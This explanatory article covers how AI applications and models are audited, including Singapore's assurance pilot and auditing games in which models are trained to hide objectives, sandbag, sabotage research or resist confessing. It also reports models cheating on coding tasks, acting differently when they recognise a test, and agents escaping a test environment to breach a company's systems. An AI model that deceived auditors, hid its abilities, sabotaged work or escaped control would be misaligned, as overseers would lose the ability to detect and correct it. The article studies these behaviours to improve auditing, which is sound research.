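Companies rarely use a language model on its own. They connect it to their documents, write instructions for it and pass its answers to staff or customers, and any of these steps can introduce a fault. *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, a post from Singapore's AI safety institute, warns that a model with strong benchmark scores may still fail once it is part of such a system.

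In 2025 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, a trial that tested whole applications. It paired 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers produced measurements and advice but no formal opinion, so these were evaluations rather than audits, though an auditor of the same applications would face most of the same decisions.

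### How the pilot worked

AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) lists the pilot's ground rules. Each application had to use a language model or something similar and be live or about to go live. The tester had to come from outside the organisations that built or deployed the application, and had to test the application, not just the model inside it.

About half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including Germany, Hong Kong and the United States. They came from ten industries, among them banking, health care and technology. Sixteen of the applications were live, though seven of these were in beta or open only to selected users. Five of the 17 "deployers" were vendors that intended their applications for use by other businesses.

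Each deployer named the risks that mattered most to it, but there was only time to test some of them during the pilot. Inaccurate answers were the most common concern. Most testers ran a few hundred test cases, and many deployer-tester pairs spent 50 to 100 hours in total.

The participants volunteered, so a company that expected an embarrassing result had little reason to join. IMDA and the Foundation were also reporting on their own programme, which they set up partly to help a market for AI testing develop. They did not ask to see the test results, so they could not say how many of the 17 applications worked well. The pilot is much better evidence of how testers work than of whether the applications were safe.

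### A hospital's report summaries

Changi General Hospital in Singapore built an application that reads reports on bowel examinations and on the tissue removed during them. It extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends follow-up based on American guidelines. The hospital hoped to use it widely without a person checking every summary, according to *CGH x Softserve* (2025), AI Verify Foundation's case study of the test.

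The hospital chose to test for wrong facts and for recommendations that departed from the guidelines. It also wanted to know whether it could trust the off-the-shelf score it had been using to grade summaries. Such a score may weight every claim equally, even though a wrong polyp count can make the whole summary useless.

SoftServe, the testing firm, used about 100 anonymised reports from the hospital's records. The hospital's team and medical experts had written down the correct answers for each. SoftServe then used scripts, not a language model, to make three main comparisons:

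1. The application's eight facts against the experts' facts.
2. Its recommendation against the experts' recommendation.
3. Its recommendation against what the guidelines would require if its own facts were right.

To make the facts easy to compare, the hospital changed the application's instructions so that it listed them in a fixed format. SoftServe therefore tested a version slightly different from the original.

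The scores are confidential, but SoftServe disclosed that the application sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. Suppose either a large polyp or a high number of polyps is enough to call a patient back early. If a patient has both, the application can miscount the polyps and still give the right advice. A test of the final answer alone would count this as a success, although the same miscount could lead to bad advice for a patient whose polyps are all small.

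The scripts had faults too, because SoftServe had not programmed some unusual cases into them. According to the case study, 100 reports can't capture the variety of real ones, and predicting accuracy in practice would take 1,000. The test took about 30 hours of staff time. A test of this size is reasonable for a trial, but it would be weak evidence for removing the human check.

### A bank's client emails

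Standard Chartered's application drafts investment emails, which the bank's relationship managers review before contacting clients. AI Verify Foundation's *StanChart X PwC Solutions* (2025) describes how the accounting firm PwC tested the application for accuracy, consistency, completeness, coherence, engagement and compliance with the bank's internal rules.

The choice of risks is harder to follow here. In the main report, the bank's priority covers both regulation and internal rules on investment advice. The case study includes internal rules and reputation but leaves out the separate category for industry regulation, which includes mis-selling financial products. The internal rules restrict language that promises returns, so they probably overlap with that category, but a reader can't tell how much.

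The test used only invented client data. The bank supplied 20 customer profiles with two draft emails for each, then worked with PwC to create more, including unusual cases. Thirteen of the pilot's 17 pairs had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. Public benchmarks can cover general risks such as toxic language, but they do not contain a bank's client data or a hospital's records. When test cases are invented, the people who write them determine which faults the test can find.

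Bank staff ran the tool themselves, and PwC examined only the finished drafts they sent. Nothing suggests that the staff held back bad drafts, but an auditor would need some way to check, such as watching them run the tool.

PwC took many of its criteria from the tool's own instructions, turned them into a checklist, and used a language model to judge what percentage of the requirements each draft met. This measures whether the tool follows the bank's instructions. If the bank forgot to require a risk warning, a draft without one could score 100%. European platform audits have a similar weakness when auditors adopt the company's own benchmarks.

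To test consistency, PwC had the tool write several drafts from the same data and measured how similar they were. A tool that made the same mistake every time would score very well, so this measure is useful only alongside the accuracy test.

PwC spent about 520 hours on the work and the bank about 100. The findings are confidential, and the only public conclusion is that the testing gave "valuable insights into the strengths and ambiguities" of the tool. The document carries a disclaimer against relying on it for any purpose beyond the pilot.

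### Language models as graders

A script can check a polyp count, but it can't judge whether an email is coherent. Human experts can, but they are slow and expensive. Testers therefore used a language model as a grader for 13 or 14 of the 17 applications (the main report gives both figures). They showed the grader the application's answer and a requirement, sometimes with a reference answer, and asked whether the application's answer met the requirement.

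These graders can make mistakes. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) warns that they may give different verdicts on the same answer, prefer longer answers, or share the weaknesses they are supposed to detect. In a guest article in the main report, PwC's Leigh Bates adds that a grader may be biased if it comes from the same model family as the application, though PwC had not observed this in its own work.

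The result also depends on how the requirement is worded. A "faithfulness" score can measure whether the source data supports each statement, or only whether the data contradicts it. If an email describes a fund's fees as low and the client's file doesn't mention fees, the email fails the first test and passes the second.

The usual safeguard is to have human experts grade some of the same answers. PwC did this for a subset of the emails, but the case study doesn't report how large the subset was or how often the experts and the grader agreed.

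Even a high rate of agreement can mislead when bad answers are rare. Suppose that experts read 200 emails and find invented facts in 10:

| Grader | Bad emails caught | Good emails wrongly flagged | Agreement with experts | Share of emails reported as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 190 | 95% | 0% |
| Imperfect but useful | 8 of 10 | 19 of 190 | 89.5% | 13.5% |

The useless grader agrees with the experts more often than the useful one, which also overstates the share of bad emails, since the true share is 5%. An auditor who relies on a grader should therefore report how many bad answers it catches and how many good ones it wrongly flags. Ten bad emails are too few to estimate well how many the grader catches, so the experts may have to write more. Someone also has to decide how accurate the grader must be before its results count as evidence.

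### Updates after the test

A deployer can change an application after it has been tested. Resaro, another of the pilot's testing firms, reports in *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* that the same model could pass or fail tests for invented facts depending on how its instructions were structured and what field it was used in. If so, rewriting the instructions could make an earlier result obsolete even if the model stays the same.

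IMDA recommends retesting at regular intervals, after user feedback reveals a gap, and after "significant changes" to the application, including a new model or new instructions. The organisation decides how often to test and has some discretion over which changes count as significant. Repeating 620 hours of work after every edit would be impractical, so automated graders have an advantage because they take less work to rerun. But a developer who keeps using the same test cases can adjust the application until it passes those cases and little else. SoftServe raised a similar possibility about the hospital's instructions.

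### How a vendor advertised its test

Resaro tested FinMate, an assistant made by the software company Tookitaki to help banks investigate possible money laundering. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025), the test used 400 case summaries and 300 questions. Resaro used synthetic data because no client data was available. The case study gives no scores.

Tookitaki later described this as "independent validation under Singapore's AI Verify program" in an article on its website, *How Initiatives Like AI Verify Make AI-Governance & Validation Protocols Integral...*. The article refers to "real-world" scenarios and lists "No Hallucinations" among the results, whereas Resaro says the testing "helped catch hallucinations". Tookitaki may have fixed whatever Resaro caught, but nobody has published evidence that none remain. The pilot had no common pass mark, and its organisers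 had not asked to see the results, so taking part did not imply their approval.

### The sandbox and testing guide in 2026

The pilot became an ongoing scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025 (OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026)). MLex's *Singapore announces global AI-assurance sandbox* (2025) reported that the sandbox would extend to AI agents and to risks such as data leaks, and would be open to sector regulators. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications (AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026)). That total seems to include the pilot's 17, since the latest group had 13. The newer applications include a hiring agent, a chatbot that gives children early emotional support, and one that answers junior doctors' questions about treatment and dosing.

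IMDA published version 1.0 of its Starter Kit in January 2026. The guide is voluntary and covers five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and adversarial prompts. It recommends testing the application's output first, then testing components such as document search even when the output looks fine.

The guide is more specific than ASB 018, the DNA software standard. It suggests at least 30 to 50 test prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, and it tells organisations to set a pass mark before testing. For example, Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, requires 95% safe responses by default, and even one failure on a high-stakes matter calls for investigation.

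Each organisation still chooses its own pass mark and can lower it afterwards if it documents good reasons. An application that scores 93% against a target of 95% could pass if its owner argues that the failures were mild. This flexibility is defensible because some failures are mild, but an outsider needs to see both the original target and the reasons for changing it.

The guide also wrongly states that roughly 10,000 prompts would detect a failure rate of one in 10,000 with 99.99% confidence, a claim that first appeared in a testing firm's guest article in the pilot report. That many randomly chosen prompts would have only about a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts.

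In May 2026 the government announced a programme to accredit AI testing firms. Accreditation could help buyers find competent testers, but the pilot's participants had also asked for standards under which two testers would reach the same result on the same system. The pilot did not measure whether testers would agree. Two applications had two testers each, but at one of them, Changi Airport's chatbot, one firm attacked the chatbot while the other mainly simulated travellers with unusual requests. The new programme could check for agreement by having two accredited firms test the same application and comparing their reports.

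## Audits of models with planted hidden behaviour

Two accredited firms could test the same application, agree that it is fine, and both be wrong. They would probably never find out, because a system with an undiscovered fault looks just like a system without one. As a result, nobody knows how often most audit methods fail.

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a particular flaw, and other people audit the model without being told what the flaw is. The first team then checks their reports against the flaw it planted. If the organisers include some models without a planted flaw, they can also count false alarms. DNA laboratories similarly test their software on samples with known contributors, but an auditing game tests the auditors.

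### Four teams and one hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes the best-known auditing game, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran at the AI company Anthropic. They trained a model to exploit quirks in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. When companies train a chatbot, a reward model scores its answers by how much people are likely to approve of them, and training pushes the chatbot towards high scores. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers that recommend films, for example, the chatbot can raise its scores by recommending films to everyone.

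Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later rebuilt the model using the same training documents, which describe 52 quirks. One quirk is adding needless decimal places. In one of their examples, the assistant tells a user that "July has 31.0 days". No single habit of this kind is alarming, and the auditors had to work out what the habits had in common.

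*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the model's hidden objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that the fourth team had no access to the model's weights (the numbers set during training) or training data, and could only send prompts and read answers.

An outsider could notice the habits in the model's ordinary answers, but their common cause was harder to find. The outside team had no copy of the training documents that spelled it out, and the model had been trained not to explain its behaviour. Some prompting techniques make a model reveal information it otherwise withholds, for instance by getting it to write the user's side of a conversation. Marks's team reported that this technique revealed information about the quirks in 1.2% of samples, and that another did so in 11.4%.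 When Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues tried both on their replica, the rates fell to nearly zero.

One failure is weak evidence that access matters, though. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the prompts-only team.

### Automated auditors

A person can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can play it again with no memory of its last attempt. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave an agent the same game the four teams had played. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which try to read what a model represents internally.

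The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts and often got stuck on an early idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Both figures may overstate the agent's ability, because the researchers had also used this game to develop it. Another of their agents, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours planted in other models, but a person then had to review many transcripts.

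These tests used only a few models. AuditBench has 56, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Four models have each behaviour. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it, and the researchers trained the models in each pair in different ways to stop them from confessing.

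The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It tried each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of every attempt:

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes many text fragments for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that gets the target to write users' messages | 53.2% |
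| A helper model that supplies the opening words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, a tool in which one model invents test scenarios for another | 30.9% |
| An adjustment to the target's internals, meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Some tools made the agent perform worse. Agents with the Petri summaries tended to investigate whatever the summaries mentioned and neglect their own questions. The honesty adjustment often led models to admit to faults they did not have.

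How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered about as much as the tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest version, in which models learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On the hardest version, which used example conversations and the stronger training, it succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool overall scored 86.6% on the easiest version. Anyone who tested it only on that version would have greatly overestimated its reliability, and a real auditor doesn't know which version they are facing.

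The scoring is generous because only one of the ten guesses had to be right. Every model also had something to find, so an agent lost no points for accusing all of them, and AuditBench gives no false alarm rate. On the other hand, using a small model as the auditor lowered the scores, and much stronger models have come out since. The figures are more useful for comparing tools than for estimating what a good auditor can do today.

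### Tests that include clean models

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether auditors could spot models that hide their abilities during evaluations (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). Three or four auditors received five models, two of which were hiding abilities. After 160 person-hours, they had classified one of the five correctly. They missed one of the two models that were hiding abilities and flagged all three benign models, partly because the benign models had harmless quirks that looked suspicious.

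The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. They caught the model they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, when random guessing would average 2.5. Retraining on a single worked example restored full performance in every model that had been hiding some of its ability. It also improved some benign models, so improvement was weak evidence that a model had been hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team of auditors and ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few to estimate an error rate.

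An auditing game at Anthropic went much better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated auditor based on Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly, which someone guessing at random would do one time in 32.

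The automated auditor's reports and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but left this evidence out when it summarised thousands of them. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. The saboteurs were also harder to spot because the benign models behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones.

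The results of these two games probably differ mainly because Anthropic's saboteurs did not try to hide, whereas Taylor's team built their models to defeat the auditors. An audit method can therefore have a good record against one kind of flaw and a very poor one against another, so a single "detection rate" would be misleading.

#### Sabotaged research records

Auditors sometimes have to judge records of an AI system's work. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had a human expert stand in for the AI. The expert carried out ten research projects honestly and then produced 12 sabotaged versions that reached wrong conclusions. Twenty-five people conducted 104 audits, spending up to 90 minutes on each, with AI assistance and permission to rerun the experiments.

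The auditors did little better than chance. Given one sabotaged record and one honest one, they were more suspicious of the sabotaged one about 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. At one reasonable threshold for flagging a record, they caught 51% of the sabotage and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest work. At a lower threshold, they caught 82% of the sabotage but wrongly flagged 73% of the honest work. They also rarely identified exactly what was wrong. Of the 33 separate acts of sabotage, 16 were missed by every human auditor who saw them.

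The best AI auditors probably did better than the humans, even though they couldn't run experiments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked the sabotaged record higher about 74% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did so about 73% of the time. With only ten projects, the gap between them and the humans could be due to chance.

The average human audit scored 21.9% for identifying the acts of sabotage, with half marks for partial answers. Taking the better answer from two audits raised the score to 33.9%. This assumes someone can tell which auditor is right, which is a large assumption when both are usually wrong.

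False alarms become a much bigger problem when sabotage is rare. The auditors believed that half of the records in this test were sabotaged. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% were, about 1.6% of the flagged records would be sabotaged, so an organisation that investigated every flag would waste about 98% of its effort.

#### Flawed medical predictions

The highest detection rate comes from far simpler systems. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare and made 24 copies with one flaw each. Some copies understated the risk for a particular group, by enough to lower a predicted risk of 50% to 27%. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. It could submit data for made-up patients and read the predictions, but could not look inside the models.

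It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It also reported many other problems. The researchers could check 1,089 reports, and 60% of those failed a test they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real irregularities too small to count, but 15% of all checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. A hospital that received such an audit would very likely find the important flaw on its list, but would have to sort through many trivial or false ones as well.

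Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary program to look for the flaws, and it found all 24. They had the large advantage of knowing which kinds of flaw to look for. Still, when an auditor has a specific worry about a simple model, a purpose-built test may need fewer resources and be more reliable than an AI investigator.

### What more access buys

These tests give conflicting evidence about the value of looking inside a model. In the game run by Marks and colleagues, the only team to fail was the one that couldn't look inside the model. In AuditBench, the best tools all worked from outside the model. Tools that read or changed the model's internals helped modestly on the easiest models and slightly hurt results on models with the stronger training against confessing.

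Access to training data may explain the difference. Bricken and colleagues found that searching the training data, along with using interpretability tools, was key to winning the first game. AuditBench's agents could read the models' internals but had no tool for searching the models' training data. If this explanation is right, companies and auditors who argue about access to weights should spend more time on access to training data.

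Goyal and colleagues studied access more systematically. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far each could see into the target, how many queries it could make and how large it was. The results depended on the question:

- To estimate how differently a model treats two groups, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access.
- To detect a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another, deeper access was decisive.
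- To detect lies by four large language models, the first step inside the model made most of the difference, and going deeper added little.

More access did not always help with kinds of lie that the auditor had not trained on. Most of the targets were also tiny, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to large models. But the general point is useful for comparing the access levels in proposed audit schemes. For example, a New York bias auditor would gain a lot from complete records of who applied, but little from the hiring tool's weights. An auditor who suspects the company of doctoring the tool's answers needs access to the tool's internals.

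### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

A detection rate for planted flaws is useful only if real flaws are about as hard to find. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by briefly training the model on one topic. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues acknowledge that this changes a small and readable part of the model, which may make the flaw easier to find than one that emerged gradually. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of model behaviour, adds that nobody knows whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

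Tests on models with planted behaviour can also overstate how hard flaws are to find. Taylor's team trained their models specifically to fool auditors, as a malicious developer might, but a flaw that arose by accident may be easier to find.

The researchers who run these games reply that only planted flaws have a known answer, so without them there would be nothing to measure against. They also try to choose realistic flaws. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues point out that exploiting a reward model is a known problem in leading models and one reason they tell users what they want to hear. Their replica also exploited quirks that the researchers had left out of the later stages of training, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of tricks. AuditBench addresses the objection by planting each behaviour in several ways and testing whether a tool works on all of them.

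This is a good defence of the games for exposing bad methods. If an auditor can't find a planted flaw, there is little reason to trust them with a subtler one. It is a weaker defence of the percentages, because a tool that finds 58% of planted behaviours might find 20% or 80% of natural ones.

Some evidence comes from behaviour that nobody planted. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes how an automated auditor tried to elicit the four steps of that misbehaviour from a different model, the Chinese GLM 5.2. The auditor elicited all four, although some took far more attempts than others.

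However, the auditor had a description of what it was looking for. Real auditors may have one too once an incident has been publicly reported, but before that they have to guess what might go wrong. Bricken's team report that their agents also found unplanted behaviours in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which is encouraging, but nobody knows how many others the agents missed.

### Models that behave differently under test

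The sample-size calculations in the earlier cases all assumed that the tests were a random sample of real use. With a language model, the sample can be biased because the model may recognise a test and respond differently. Fortune (2025) reported that the testing organisation Apollo Research found low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but could not rule out that these were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness".

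Suppose a model gives reckless financial advice in 4% of real conversations but in only 1% of conversations it takes to be tests. An auditor who runs 1,000 tests will see about ten failures and report a rate near 1%. Running 100,000 tests would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 4%.

Who is asking can also matter. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues. They gave Claude models identical tasks and changed only who the user appeared to be, through details such as an email address and a saved note. The 280 identities were well-known people in AI, unknown people at the same organisations, celebrities, and members of the public.

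On average the effects were small. With the names of well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just predicted, and it scored other answers 0.11 points lower out of ten. Its refusal rate barely changed. A few names had larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence fell by 5 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. The researchers compared 24 models from several companies, and her name lowered this confidence in 22 of them.

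Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their visible reasoning, the notes a model writes before it answers. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%, although their behaviour still shifted. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among the new models, at 63%. An auditor who reads the reasoning of most new models will therefore find almost no signs that the model recognised them, but can't conclude from this that it treated them like anyone else.

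The study mostly measured what models say about themselves and how they mark answers, and the researchers pursued only tasks on which a pilot had shown an effect. It therefore does not show that models behave well for auditors and badly for everyone else. In one pilot task, where the model judged whether transcripts contained cheating, identity made no detectable difference.

Shifts this small would also rarely change an audit's result. If one carried over to a pass rate, an application might score 94.5% with the public and 95.9% with an auditor, which would matter only if the pass mark lay between the two scores, at 95% for example. But ruling out a small shift takes many answers. For a behaviour that appears in half of all answers, an auditor would need roughly 20,000 independent answers under each of two identities to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.4 points.

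#### The tester's own choices

An auditor's set-up can change the result much more than this. Automated tests often look artificial, so Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor real software code and instructions to use. Their score for how well the tests pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which models cheated on coding tasks did not change significantly.

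Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Audit tools of the trade* and got a different result. Giving the auditor a real codebase cut the average cheating score, on a scale from 1 to 10, from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing of auditor and target and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. Showing the auditor records of the target's past behaviour raised the score in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that increase also appeared when the auditor saw only a summary of the benchmark the records came from.

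The target models were the same throughout, so two auditors could use the same tool on the same model and report that it cheats rarely or often, depending only on the background material they supplied. Slater and colleagues ran only about 20 tests per combination and found no consistent effect on the two other behaviours they tested, but an audit report that gives a cheating rate without describing the set-up is clearly of little use. Anthropic also warns that failure rates from one of its own searches may be far from those in ordinary use, because the search deliberately looked for interesting failures.

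#### Sampling real use

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling real interactions does not let anyone anticipate problems.

Both are right, and the two kinds of evidence complement each other. Tests can put a model in situations that have not yet come up, while records of real use, where privacy rules allow access to them, show how it behaves in practice. An auditor with both can compare how often a behaviour appears in each. If a model gives reckless advice in 1% of tests and 4% of real conversations about the same subjects, the tests were a poor sample, and the auditor should say so in the report.

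## Outside reviews of AI developers' own risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports in which it argues that its models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Since 2025, it has had several of these reports reviewed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. METR draws on its own tests, but in these reviews it mainly judges whether Anthropic's evidence supports the report's conclusion.

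Two of the reports concern sabotage risk, the risk that a model, acting on its own, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning its successors' training data. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, put this risk at "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025. They wrote the report partly to practice for duties that Anthropic might later take on, and released it with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

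A second report covered a newer model, and METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) in March. In May, METR published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), on whether the same model could automate scientific research.

| Review | Claim under review | Time from start to publication | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
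| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | 10 weeks | Agrees |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | 4 weeks | Agrees, but finds several supporting claims weak |
| May 2026 | The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | 9 weeks | Agrees, but finds the report's evidence inadequate |

### What METR could see

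For the first review, METR received the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind an internal ruling on how autonomous the model was. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability.

METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat, and METR had interviewed one person by the time it published. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is weak evidence that the answers were accurate.

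METR's written questions achieved more. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning a worse guide to what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An auditor who had only tested the finished model could easily have missed this.

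METR had to take Anthropic's word for other answers. Anthropic's argument depended partly on the model's similarity to earlier ones, but METR could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computation it had used to train this model than the earlier ones.

For the March review, METR saw five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, along with a draft of the internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Some answers led METR to drop or downgrade an objection, while others increased its concerns. For example, Anthropic disclosed that one experiment had methodological problems and probably overstated a worrying ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected errors.

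### The survey of 16 employees

Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of Anthropic's autonomy tests to rule out dangerous abilities, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could.

Five of the 16 had originally given a different answer. Three had said it was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR objected that the follow-up could have pressured them, since Anthropic had questioned only the answers that implied more risk.

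The lowest answer respondents could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic would therefore have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold even if every respondent had put the chance at 40%. METR also criticised the introduction to the key question, which described it as being about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

Anthropic's count was also wrong. One of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up, but Anthropic counted the missing response as a negative one, which METR called a significant issue. METR had written in March that all five had changed their answers, and learned otherwise from Anthropic while preparing the May review. A reviewer who works from a company's summaries can repeat the company's mistakes, and METR received only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

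### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

In the May review, METR wrote that it would "likely disagree" with Anthropic if it had only the report's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any risky field of science.

The March review has a milder version of the same split. METR was "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main supporting claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR suspected that the model could recognise tests as artificial. METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, but added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

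Each review therefore contains two judgements, one on the risk and one on Anthropic's argument about it. A headline that METR "agrees" with Anthropic covers only the first. The second addresses whether Anthropic can demonstrate that its models are safe, and it was much less favourable in 2026 than in 2025.

Public use also has limits as evidence for a safety case. It comes after release, so it cannot help a company decide whether to release the model. A record without incidents also rules out conspicuous failures better than concealed failures, the main concern in a report on sabotage.

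### Reviewing an argument and testing a model

Someone who tests a model chooses tasks and produces new evidence, and the main danger is missing a behaviour, as the auditing games showed. A reviewer of a company's argument instead looks for claims that don't follow, evidence that is weaker than it sounds, and considerations the company left out. In May, for instance, METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, a possibility Anthropic had missed in its argument.

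A review can cover questions that no single test can answer, such as whether a model's limited abilities and the company's safeguards together make sabotage difficult. But the company decides which risks to discuss and supplies most of the evidence. Although METR questioned Anthropic's framing, it was still responding to an argument that Anthropic had written.

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR took the other approach and built its own case about AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but that they could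 not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

The two conclusions are compatible, although METR's sounds more alarming than "very low", because a small rogue deployment is far less serious than a catastrophe. The difference in emphasis is still useful. Anthropic asked whether its model would contribute to a disaster, while METR asked what the agents could start and whether anyone could stop them.

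### Judgements without an agreed standard

None of the three reviews attaches a probability to "very low". The closest METR comes is to suggest that the survey offer an answer such as "very unlikely", meaning below 1%, but that answer would concern the model's abilities rather than a catastrophe. The summary of METR's first review calls the risk "low", while the body calls it "very low". The difference can matter, because Anthropic later raised its own rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists. Without probabilities, a reader can't tell how much more worried the company has become.

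METR's grades for faults have a similar problem, because they depend on what else METR knows. METR calls an issue "critical" if it is severe enough to make METR disagree with the report's key conclusion, and "significant" if it creates meaningful doubt but not disagreement. In May, METR wrote that without outside evidence it might have graded some issues critical. A reviewer without METR's test results could therefore find the same faults in the same report and reject its conclusion.

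Anthropic had also not specified what frequency or kind of misbehaviour would suggest dangerous goals and so count against the claim. METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, against five for the previous model, although its methods of checking differed between the two. Without an agreed threshold, nobody could say whether 19 was too many. In future, Anthropic could state in advance which results would change its conclusion, and METR has asked for more claims that a test could prove wrong.

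### Redactions and the veto

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic examined each review before publication. This led to no changes in 2025. In March 2026, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the model's training had changed. The May review had no redactions.

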